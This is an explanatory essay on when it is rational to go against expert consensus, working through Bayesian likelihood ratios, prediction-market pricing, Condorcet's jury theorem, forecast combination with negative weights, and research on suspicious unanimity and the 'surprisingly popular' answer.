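# When It Is Rational to Bet Against Expert Consensus

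## What does it mean to bet against expert consensus?

An expert consensus is the position that most recognised experts on a question hold or, when they make forecasts, the median or average forecast. Most people rely on such positions without thinking about it. Patients take the drugs that medical associations recommend, and finance ministries plan budgets around economists' growth forecasts. A minority do the opposite. Contrarian investors buy shares that analysts dislike, and some writers treat wide agreement among scientists or economists as a warning sign in itself. Whether going against the consensus is ever rational depends partly on theory about evidence and betting odds, and partly on how such bets have turned out.

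The word "contrarian" covers several different acts. Suppose a company is about to run the last large trial of a new drug, and 90% of the specialists in the disease expect the drug to work. Because the specialists like it, one observer concludes that it will fail. Another thinks that specialists tend to be too optimistic and rates the drug's chances lower than they do, but still above 50%. A third, a pharmacologist, has found a mistake in the earlier trials. A fourth, a gambler, agrees that the drug will probably work but buys a ticket that pays if it fails, because the ticket is cheap. Only the first treats the specialists' opinion as evidence against the drug.

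### Kinds of consensus

The 90% in the example is the share of surveyed specialists who expect success, which is easy to misread as the probability of success. If each of those 90 in a hundred put the chance at 65%, the median forecast among all hundred would be 65%. If the 90 were nearly sure, the median might be 95%. The survey result would be the same in both cases.

The wording of a question also affects how many experts agree. In June 2023 Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, which looks low for such a settled fact. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, so lack of expertise does not explain the dissent. At CONICET, Argentina's main public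 research body, only 78% agreed. When the team surveyed CONICET again with a plainer statement in Spanish, that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Some of the original dissent probably came from scientists who hold that nothing in science is beyond doubt, and some from people who just enjoy disagreeing. Vickers and colleagues suggest treating roughly 93% as a solid consensus under the stricter wording. So 90% support for the drug could mean near-unanimity or a mild shared hunch, depending on the question.

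The consensus also depends on which experts are asked. *Is my view contrarian?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of scholars who specialise in arguments about God's existence. Most are theists, but people who don't believe in God seldom choose that career, so the majority formed before the scholars knew the arguments. Among philosophers in general, about 73% are atheists. Disease specialists may have a milder version of the same problem if many of them entered the field because they believed in this type of drug. Even similar groups can differ. *Is my view contrarian?* also cites polls from two conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, held two years apart, that included the same question about when a useful quantum computer would arrive. The median answer was 10–25 years at one and 25–50 years at the other.

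An official statement is a consensus that a panel has negotiated. The panel has to decide how much agreement is enough, and no gold standard exists for that threshold, according to the *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, which is guidance for medical panels on reporting their methods. A panel on infection control in surgery might want near-unanimity, while one choosing research priorities might accept less. Negotiation also tends to leave out extreme possibilities. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, drew attention to expected outcomes when policymakers also needed to hear about the extremes. If a specialists' society announces that a drug "is likely to help", a reader who worries about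 a rare but fatal side effect may disagree with the summary without disagreeing with any of the specialists.

A market price differs from other forms of consensus because anyone with money can help set it. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on future events, a yes-or-no ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 90 cents is naturally read as a 90% probability. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared the prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts with what happened and found them fairly accurate. But a price need not equal traders' average belief. The paper cites a result by the economist Charles Manski: if risk-neutral traders put all their money on whichever ticket they prefer, a price *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*², or 81% to 99% when the price is 90 cents. Other economists have shown that price and average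 belief are equal if traders are more cautious (they maximise the logarithm of their wealth) and their beliefs are spread symmetrically. Prices can be accurate even when many traders are partisan, because marginal traders set the price, and they step in when they think it is wrong. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices beat the simple average of the forecasters' own probabilities.

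### Prior and likelihood ratio

When an outsider hears that 90% of specialists expect a drug to work, how much the outsider should change their own estimate depends on two quantities. The first is the prior, which is the probability, say 50%, that the outsider gave the drug of working before hearing the specialists' view, perhaps based on the record of similar drugs. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the specialists are to back a drug like this if it works than if it doesn't.

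Suppose specialists unite in this way behind 60% of the drugs that go on to work and 20% of the duds. The ratio is then 3, and multiplying even odds by 3 gives three to one, or a 75% chance that the drug works. Specialists like these can be far too enthusiastic and still be informative. If they backed working drugs and duds equally often, the ratio would be 1 and their opinion would carry no information, so the outsider would stay at 50%. Experts are anti-predictive when they back duds more often than drugs that work. The ratio is then below 1, and their support lowers a drug's chances.

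### Four ways to go against the specialists

**Inversion** is believing or betting the opposite of a consensus because it is the consensus, with no separate evidence on the question. It works only if the experts are anti-predictive, meaning wrong more often than chance, and such experts are rare. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so experts could score well below half only if their answers were consistently and inversely related to the truth. The LessWrong page *reversed stupidity is not intelligence* objects that bad reasoning yields conclusions that have little to do with the truth, so negating them does not help.

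The objection allows for exceptions. A reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's own condition for an exception. The existence of embarrassing flying-saucer cults could count as evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress such cults, making them less likely in a world with aliens than in one without (a likelihood ratio below 1). For the drug, one would need a similar explanation, for instance that companies pay specialists for endorsements and pay most when the drug is weak.

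**Discounting** a consensus means giving it less weight, and so moving back towards what one would believe without it. In a March 2022 essay for the economics website Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner describes it as a weighted average, with a weight *f* on one's own view and 1 − *f* on the consensus. If the specialists' median forecast for the drug is also 90%, the outsider's own view is 50%, and *f* is a quarter, the result is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 90 = 80%. Because the average always lies between the two numbers, no amount of discounting takes someone who started at 50% to the view that the drug will probably fail. People who say "the experts have been wrong before" and then predict the opposite have slipped from discounting into inversion.

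Sumner also uses auctions to argue for keeping *f* small. When ten oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, the winner is usually the one that overestimated their value the most. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's is in the same position as the winning bidder, and should suspect that they have made an error.

**Independent dissent** is disagreeing with a consensus because of evidence about the question itself. The pharmacologist who has found a mistake in the earlier trials, for example, would doubt the drug whatever the specialists thought. Such dissent can be rational, but most of it is still wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted at the start of *Is my view contrarian?*, holds that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that honest contrarians should admit this and point to outside signs that their case is an exception.

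Sumner's test is more demanding about the argument itself. Before dissenting, one should be able to explain why the majority disagrees. A layman who reads a persuasive attack on the theory of evolution and can't think of a reply should still reject it, because nearly all scientists do and presumably know something the layman doesn't. The pharmacologist passes if she knows why her colleagues weren't troubled by the mistake and can show that their reason fails. (Someone who thinks the drug works but costs too much isn't dissenting in this sense at all. That is a difference in values.)

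**Betting against the price** means betting against the consensus outcome because its odds are wrong, even if that outcome is still the more likely one.

### The ten-cent ticket

A market sells tickets on whether the drug trial will succeed. A "yes" ticket costs 90 cents, a "no" ticket costs 10 cents, and each pays $1 if it wins. If you put the chance of success at 80%, you agree with the specialists that the drug will probably work. But by your estimate a "no" ticket has a 20% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 20 cents to you, twice its price.

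If 100 different drugs had the same odds, one "no" ticket on each would cost $10 in all. If you are right about the chances, 80 of those tickets lose and 20 pay a dollar each, so you get back $20. Someone who bought "yes" on every drug would be right 80 times, but would pay $90 and get back $80. A bet against the consensus can therefore be sound even if you expect the drug to succeed, as long as the chance of failure is higher than the 10% implied by the price.

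Trading costs reduce the expected profit from betting against the market price. Bürgi and colleagues describe a fee that Kalshi charged people who accepted a standing offer in the years they studied, which works out at about 0.6 cents on a ten-cent ticket. The prices of the two sides can also add up to more than the payout. In one inflation market in May 2025, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72, so a buyer of both paid $1.04 for a certain dollar. A small disagreement with the price, such as 89% against 90%, is therefore hardly worth acting on.

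A worse problem for the holder of the ten-cent ticket is that buyers of Kalshi contracts priced at ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. This is the favourite–longshot bias, long known from racetracks, in which bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues found it in every year from 2021 to 2025, though it was weaker in 2025. Someone who habitually bought the cheap side of lopsided markets without a good reason in each case would have lost heavily, so your 80% needs such a reason.

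How much to stake depends on how far you trust your own estimate. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, would put 11% of your money on "no" here if your 80% estimate is correct. Sumner quotes the financial theorist Kent Osband on how to allow for doubt about that estimate. If you think the market is as likely to be right as you are, your estimate moves to 85% and your stake halves. You can therefore discount your estimate and still bet against the price, as most sensible bettors do.

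### Being right and being paid

A doctor deciding whether to enrol a patient in a drug trial wants to know how likely the drug is to work. If the specialists are right, she should agree with them, however many others do too. A bettor also has to consider the price. If a "yes" ticket that pays $1 costs 90 cents and wins nine times in ten, the buyer gets back 90 cents on average and makes no profit, because the price already reflects the correct odds. A bettor can expect to profit only when the price is wrong. The doctor could therefore enrol the patient and buy a "no" ticket without contradicting herself, if she thinks the drug is likely enough to work to justify enrolment but less likely than the price implies.

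A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still make money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is much further from the truth than the price is, yet makes ten cents on average from each "yes" ticket, because the true probability is also above the price. Gu and colleagues also show that accuracy alone isn't enough for profit. The forecast must differ enough from the price while staying accurate enough, and the bettor must size the bets well and cover trading costs. On one leaderboard that turns AI systems' forecasts into bets, every system lost money, including several that were more accurate than the market.

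*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested election forecasting models by calculating the returns of an imaginary investor who traded on their probabilities. No poll-based model would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests. In the Senate races, the models and the market mostly agreed, so the investor bet little and roughly broke even.

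## When is what experts say evidence for the opposite?

In the drug example, the step from even odds to three to one was an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. When experts affirm a claim,

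odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance they would affirm it if true ÷ chance they would affirm it if false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, evidence supports a claim only when this ratio is above 1, so what experts say is evidence for the opposite only when the ratio is below 1.

| Prior | Experts affirm it if true | Experts affirm it if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
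|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 2/3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 8 to 19 | 30% |

The experts in the first row affirm 40% of the false claims they assess. That is a poor record, but a listener should still move towards their view. Only the third row justifies treating what experts say as evidence for the opposite. Those experts are also informative when they decline to affirm a claim, because its probability then rises to 60%.

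The fourth row is the easiest to misread, because an expert endorsement can be evidence for a claim even when most such endorsements are wrong. Suppose 1,000 compounds are in development for a very difficult disease and 50 of them work. Specialists endorse 40 of the 50 that work and 95 of the 950 that don't, so 95 of their 135 endorsements, or about 70%, are mistaken. An outsider who looks only at the endorsed compounds is right to doubt the next endorsement. But the endorsement still makes failure less likely, since a bet on failure wins 95% of the time for a compound picked at random and about 70% of the time for an endorsed one.

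Experts can be anti-predictive even when most of the claims they affirm are true. If the experts in the third row affirm a claim that started at 90%, its odds fall from 9:1 to 6:1, which is 86%. To end up believing the opposite of what experts say, you need a likelihood ratio below 1 and a prior low enough for that ratio to bring the claim's probability below 50%.

Lists of famous expert blunders don't show whether expert opinion is evidence for the opposite, because they leave out how often the same experts affirm true claims. Chance can also produce a record that looks reliably wrong. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. If 1,000 pundits each toss a coin for ten questions, about 11 of them will get at most one right. Anyone looking for a pundit to bet against will find those 11, but their next answers are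 as likely to be right as wrong.

### Reversed stupidity

Yudkowsky first objected to inversion in a December 2007 blog post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", and did so again in an essay for an online debate on political psychology, collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In the essay he imagines a friend who is wrong on 99% of yes-or-no controversies, so that anyone who reversed the friend's answers would be right 99% of the time. But to be wrong that reliably, the friend would have to gather good evidence and process it correctly before giving the wrong answer. "You would need to be superintelligent just to be that stupid", he writes. The friend has a likelihood ratio of 1/99, while people who reason badly in the ordinary way have a ratio near 1, which means their answers are little evidence either way.

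Yudkowsky also suggests why inversion is tempting. When many low-status people babble about aliens, belief in aliens loses prestige, and others feel uncomfortable agreeing with it in public. They can easily mistake that discomfort for evidence that the belief is false.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, thought the maxim too strong. In his reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, he imagines two archaeologists, both Mormon, who publish on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, which is a Mormon belief. The other claims to have evidence that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines, which nobody believes. Alexander would pay much more attention to the second paper, since its author presumably had some new reason for such an odd idea. He would lose interest if he learned that a large community of Mormons interpret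 scripture as saying the same about Zulus.

Illustrative numbers show how the two positions fit together. Suppose the Zulu claim starts at 1%. A paper by a respected archaeologist with no apparent motive to make it up might have a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the claim's probability to about 17%. A reader who then learns of the religious motive cuts the ratio to nearly 1, and the probability drops back to about 1%. The bad reasons have lowered the probability, as Alexander says, but only to where it started. This report calls that discounting. Yudkowsky was objecting to people who think bad reasons push the probability below its starting point.

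Alexander adds that reversed stupidity can never bring an idea below its prior. That holds when people have a motive to assert something whether or not it is true, but commenters under his post found exceptions. A pathological liar is more likely to assert something if it is false, so the liar's assertions are evidence for the opposite. Another commenter pointed to claims that many people have badly wanted to prove. If they have searched for years and found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist, and the claim deserves a lower probability than one nobody has looked into.

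The second exception can arise even when experts are honest. Their weak support for a claim is evidence against it when they would have supported it more strongly if it were true. A reference letter that praises only a candidate's punctuality lowers her chances, because a referee who thought well of her work would have said so. Similarly, if specialists have every reason to promote a drug but say after ten years only that it "may benefit some patients", that is a reason to think it doesn't do much.

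The philosophers Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, draw a similar distinction for people who get bad news about their own judgement. An unreliable faculty doesn't track the truth well, while an anti-reliable one tends to give wrong answers. Egan and Elga hold that learning you have one calls for an "extremely different" response from learning you have the other. For an outsider listening to experts, this means discounting what unreliable experts say and believing the opposite of what anti-reliable experts say. Their case also suggests why anti-predictive experts are rare. Experts who found that they were wrong on 60% of yes-or-no questions could start giving the opposite answer and be right on 60%. Such a record can last only if the experts don't know about it or have a reason other than accuracy for saying what they say.

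### Condorcet's jury theorem

If each expert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding more experts can make the majority very likely to be wrong. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability, *p*, and the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. People often cite this result in favour of democracy and the wisdom of crowds.

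If *p* is below one half, the same mathematics makes larger juries less accurate, so the best size for a jury is one. When each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 37% of the time, a majority of 101 about 16%, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand. An outsider who knew this could do the opposite of what the jury of 1,001 decided and almost never be wrong. This is the strongest theoretical case for inversion.

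Expert opinion is evidence for the opposite only if you know that *p*, the chance that each expert is right, is below one half for the question at hand, and that is hard to know. Suppose a thousand people vote on which of two lines is longer, and the lines are drawn so that the shorter one looks longer. Most of them will get it wrong. But an outsider can predict this only by recognising the illusion, and then they have separate evidence about the lines and don't need the vote. Without that knowledge, it is sensible to assume that people can usually tell which of two lines is longer, so *p* is above one half.

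The independence premise is also a problem. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that the theorem's two premises, independent voters and competent voters, are in fundamental tension. The lines are one example. People are competent across all sorts of drawings, but their errors aren't independent, because an illusion fools nearly everyone at once. Their errors may be independent for one particular drawing, but then nobody knows whether *p* is high or low until they know which drawing it is. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore doubt that huge groups are infallible. The conclusion that huge groups can be infallibly wrong rests on the same independence premise, so it deserves the same doubt.

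### Questions with no single opposite

Condorcet's voters had two options, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. Most questions people ask experts have more than two possible answers. Suppose a food-poisoning outbreak has ten suspect foods, each with a 10% chance of being the source, and the experts name lettuce. Suppose also that these experts are so anti-predictive that they are half as likely to name lettuce if it is the source as if it isn't. The odds of lettuce fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, or about 5%. The other 95% is split among nine foods, so each rises from 10% to about 10.5%. Even if the experts were certain to be wrong, each of the other foods would rise only to about 11%.

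With only two possible answers, experts who are always wrong reveal the right one. But when any of ten foods could have made people ill, they rule out only one, and an outsider still has almost no idea which food was responsible. The LessWrong page *reversed stupidity is not intelligence* makes the same point about theories in general: there are "a million ways to get it wrong". A gambler can still bet on "not lettuce", but that was already 90% likely before the experts spoke, and their mistake raised the probability by only five points.

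A numerical estimate has no clear opposite. If economists forecast inflation of 3%, the opposite could be minus 3%, anything above 3%, or anything below it. Knowing that economists are usually wrong doesn't help a reader choose, since a forecast can miss in either direction. But a reader can correct for a known bias in one direction. If a group of stock analysts has overestimated companies' profit growth by four percentage points on average, a reader should lower their forecast of 12% to 8%. The reader then expects slower growth than the analysts do, but still expects profits to grow. The analysts' forecasts remain useful, because profits will probably grow faster at a company with a 20% forecast than at one with a 12% forecast.

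### Recalibrating a forecast

Suppose events that experts call 70% likely have happened only 40% of the time. The right estimate for the next such event is then 40%, because that is how often such events happen. This record doesn't support reversing the experts' forecast to 30%, which is the chance they give that the event won't happen.

Using the mirror image of the experts' forecast instead of the corrected forecast can cost a bettor money. If events that experts give a 70% chance happen 40% of the time, a "no" ticket that pays $1 is worth 60 cents. Someone who uses the mirror image, 30%, thinks the ticket is worth 70 cents, so they would pay 65 cents for it and lose five cents on average. The mistake would be worse if the events happened 55% of the time, because the corrected forecast would still favour the event while the mirror image would favour the other side.

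A record like this doesn't by itself show that the experts are anti-predictive, since that depends on how common such events are. If half of all comparable events happen, a 70% forecast lowers the chance of one from 50% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2/3. If only a fifth of them happen, the same forecast raises the chance from 20% to 40%, a ratio of about 2.7. In the second case the experts can tell which events are likelier than usual but overestimate how likely they are, so their forecasts are still useful to an outsider who can correct the numbers.

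The corrected figure of 40% is itself an estimate. If it comes from only 25 past forecasts, chance could easily have moved it by ten points, so a careful reader would move only part of the way from 70% to 40%.

### Negative weights

Moving one's estimate away from a forecast is sometimes the best way to use it, even when the forecaster is not anti-predictive. Sumner's weighted average always falls between one's own view and the consensus, because neither weight is negative. But in 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weights minimize the error of a combined forecast, and their formula allows weights below 0 or above 1.

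Call the typical size of the two forecasters' errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ (strictly, these are standard deviations, and both forecasters are right on average). Call the correlation between their errors *ρ*. The best weight on the first forecaster is

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

and the second forecaster gets 1 − *w*. Let the first forecaster's errors be twice as large as the second's, so that *σ*₁ = 2 and *σ*₂ = 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The top of the fraction is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the bottom is 4 + 1 − 3.2 = 1.8. The worse forecaster gets a weight of minus one third, and the better one gets four thirds.

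If the worse forecaster says that inflation will be 5% and the better one says 4%, the best combined forecast is 4/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 5, or about 3.7%, which is lower than both. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains the reason in detail. Highly correlated forecasters tend to miss on the same side, and the worse one tends to miss by more. So when the worse forecaster's number is higher, both are probably too high, and the gap between them shows roughly how far to correct the better forecast. In this example the combination's typical error is about 0.89, compared with 1 for the better forecaster alone.

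The worse forecaster's weight turns negative when the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is greater than *σ*₂ ÷ *σ*₁, which is one half here. At exactly one half the weight is zero, and below that the ordinary advice to average applies. Radchenko and colleagues also show that negative weights can be best even when the random parts of the errors are uncorrelated, if past misses suggest that both forecasters are currently off in the same direction.

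In practice the weights are hard to estimate. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.95 and the first one's errors are 10% larger than the second's, the formula gives the first a weight of about −0.4. If the second one's errors are 10% larger instead, the first gets about +1.4. A few unlucky quarters could move the estimate from one to the other. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, tries to explain why weights estimated this way often perform poorly. The usual response is to set any negative weight to zero.

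Radchenko and colleagues combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, allowing negative weights only down to a limit chosen from past data. Compared with a simple average of the forecasters, the best versions of this method improved forecasts by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. So giving some forecasters negative weight can produce better forecasts than counting them all equally.

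This doesn't justify inverting the worse forecast, because the correction depends on the gap between it and a better one. Someone who has only the worse forecast, 5%, should expect inflation of around 5%, and should expect higher inflation if that forecast rises to 6%.

The same condition applies to a contrarian who wants to put a negative weight on the experts. She needs good evidence that her errors are smaller than theirs by a wide enough margin, given how strongly the two are correlated. If she is only as accurate as the experts, no correlation below 1 justifies a negative weight. If her errors are twice the size of theirs and the correlation is still 0.8, her own view gets the weight of minus one third. So if she thinks inflation will be 5% and the experts say 4%, she should forecast 3.7%.

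## Can strong agreement be a sign of error?

Condorcet's large majorities are reliable only if the voters err independently, which experts rarely do. Specialists in a field read the same journals, and many trained in the same departments or depend on the same funders. Suppose one specialist's endorsement of a drug has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five specialists reach that view independently, the ratios multiply to 243, and an outsider who began at even odds should be 99.6% sure that the drug works. If all five took their view from one review article, their endorsements provide little more evidence than one would, and the outsider should be only about 75% sure.

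*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this loss in yes-or-no votes. When the answers of any two voters have a correlation of *γ*, the vote share of *n* voters varies as much as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred experts count for about nine independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number above ten. A large majority will still be right if the shared influences only add noise. But if something misleads most of the group on a particular question, as the optical illusion did with the two lines, extra voters don't help.

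Contact between experts can make this worse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reviews research finding that social influence amplifies errors people already share, although a simple majority vote remains hard to beat consistently. An article on the *value of independence between experts* adds that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis.

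All of this is a reason to discount an agreement among like-minded experts. It doesn't yet make the agreement a bad sign.

### The Roman pot

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which too much agreement lowers confidence. A Roman-era clay pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so it comes back positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. Repeating the test should show where the pot was made.

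There is also a hidden fault. A few potteries added large amounts of the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of all finds, half of them British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they come from. An ordinary British pot has only a 2.8% chance of giving ten positives in a row, because the test is so often wrong. A contaminated pot has a 35% chance. Each further positive therefore makes contamination more plausible, and for a contaminated pot the results carry no information about origin. The paper's figures give these probabilities:

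| Positive results in a row | British, if contamination never happened | Contaminated, at a 1% rate | British, at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 7% | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 75% | 62% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

Confidence peaks at five unanimous results and then sinks back towards 50%.

### Police line-ups

Gunn and colleagues applied the same calculation to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. In an experiment they cite, people watched a staged crime and then tried to identify the culprit. When he was in the line-up, 48% failed to pick him, and when he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway. In a line-up of six, that means about 13% would pick an innocent suspect by chance. Gunn and colleagues assumed that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, for instance because nobody else fits the description, and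 that in those line-ups 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, that chance peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*. He didn't believe a news report's claim that, as more witnesses agree, the chance that they are right falls until it is no better than a random guess. He suspected that the result depended on an independence assumption, and he saw no data on police line-ups in the paper. He liked the mathematics but was disturbed that everyone was so willing to apply it to real cases.

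Much of this is fair. The witnesses' error rates come from an experiment, but the 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and the whole decline depends on them. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real line-ups may have any degree of bias, and that the police may run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others. The probability of guilt falls back to the prior, which is "no better than a random guess" only because the model sets the prior at 50%.

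For experts, the more important assumption is that an honest witness is often wrong. If the pot test were right 99% of the time, ten positives in a row would make it 99.6% likely that the pot was British, and more positives would raise that probability. Unanimity suggests a fault only when a faulty process is more likely to produce it than a sound one. Complete agreement on a hard question with patchy evidence is therefore more suspicious than astronomers' agreement that the Earth is round, which we would expect anyway.

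### Faults that depend on the truth

However many positives come back, the pot never becomes more likely to be Italian than British. The likelihood ratio of *n* positives in a row is

(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ)

The contamination terms in the numerator and denominator are the same, and 0.7ⁿ is always larger than 0.3ⁿ, so the ratio gets close to 1 but stays above it. Similarly, an outsider who decides that a scientific field's unanimity comes entirely from fashion, or from a funder who would have wanted the same answer whether or not it was true, should go back to their prior. That explanation alone doesn't make the unanimity evidence against the field's view.

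Too much agreement can still justify a bet against the price. For example, traders unaware of contamination might charge a cent or two for a ticket worth ten cents, which pays $1 if a pot with ten straight positives is Italian.

The opposite conclusion becomes reasonable when the chance of a fault depends on the truth. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%, because signs of contamination would also be evidence of British origin. By the same reasoning, if 80% of contaminated pots were Italian, a long enough run of positives would leave the pot only 20% likely to be British. But confidence that it was British would still climb to 93% after five positives, and Italy would become the better guess only after eighteen in a row.

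Strong agreement among experts can be a sign of error when the pressure to agree appears mostly if the claim is false. Suppose drug companies pay most for endorsements of weak drugs, and specialists left to themselves usually disagree over details. Unanimous praise for a drug is then a warning that it may be weak. A contrarian who makes this argument has to show both that experts are under pressure to agree and that the pressure would be weaker if they were right. Most complaints about groupthink address only the first point, which justifies giving the consensus less weight but not betting against it.

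### What a few dissenters add

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that outsiders should trust a consensus more when the experts who hold it disagree about other questions. People who distrust a consensus often draw the opposite conclusion from such disagreements. Some climate sceptics, for example, argue that scientists who can't agree on whether warming recently paused shouldn't be trusted on whether humans cause it.

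Experts may agree because each weighed the evidence, or because they all followed some authority or one another, and the agreement alone doesn't show which. But if the same experts disagree about other theories in their field, anyone who attributes their agreement to crowd-following has to explain why they didn't follow the crowd there too. In Dellsén's probabilistic version of this argument, disagreement on other questions supports the consensus if it is more common among experts whose consensus is justified than among experts whose consensus isn't. He thinks it is, because a group that accepts one theory on poor evidence agrees easily and would probably agree on more theories.

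One objection is that disagreement shows that some of the experts are irrational. Dellsén replies that it doesn't show that they all are, and that the rational ones also accept the consensus theory. He limits the argument to theories within one field, since physicists' disagreement about God is not evidence about physics. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the experts' evidence justifies the theory, and a justified theory can still be false.

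The argument is weakest when experts face pressure to conform on only one question. They might argue freely about everything else and still conform on the one topic that matters to their funders. Dellsén answers that this explanation is less simple, since it needs a special reason for that topic. That is a good reply to a contrarian who only suspects such pressure, but not to one who can document it.

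In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén considers dissent about the consensus theory itself. Experiments have found that people conform to a majority most when it is unanimous, and much less once anyone dissents. Scientists can conform too, as when several French physicists in the early twentieth century reported seeing N-rays, a supposed form of radiation, after their eminent colleague René Blondlot announced he had discovered them.

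Dellsén illustrates the effect with an outsider who already knows that 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. Each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting it if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The outsider also allows a 1% chance that nearly all of the 49 copy the majority. On these figures, the theory gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. Unanimous agreement still supports the theory, but only about as strongly as agreement among 86 would.

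Dellsén applies this to human-caused warming. About 97% of the climate papers that take a position on it endorse it, and he thinks this is plausibly better evidence than 100% would be. So a sceptic who finds a handful of dissenting scientists has, if anything, strengthened the case for the majority. The size of the effect depends on Dellsén's assumed numbers, and he excludes settled matters that nobody expects experts to get wrong, such as the cause of tuberculosis. The dissent also has to reflect independent judgement about the theory, whereas some of the dissent over the cause of COVID-19 probably reflected only dislike of a survey's wording.

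### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes an outsider can identify a mistaken majority without knowing anything about the subject. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a big, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which here is "no".

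The reasoning behind the rule compares two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People who know both figures, but not which world they live in, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the prediction, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

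Votes alone can't show that a majority is wrong. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same split of votes and the same level of confidence on each side. Two thirds of people vote yes on both, but the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. The rule can overturn a majority because it also uses what people know about one another's beliefs. In the researchers' simulations, a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, while a majority of 55% was barely better than chance. By that measure, larger majorities are less likely to be wrong.

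Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little room to differ from a majority vote.

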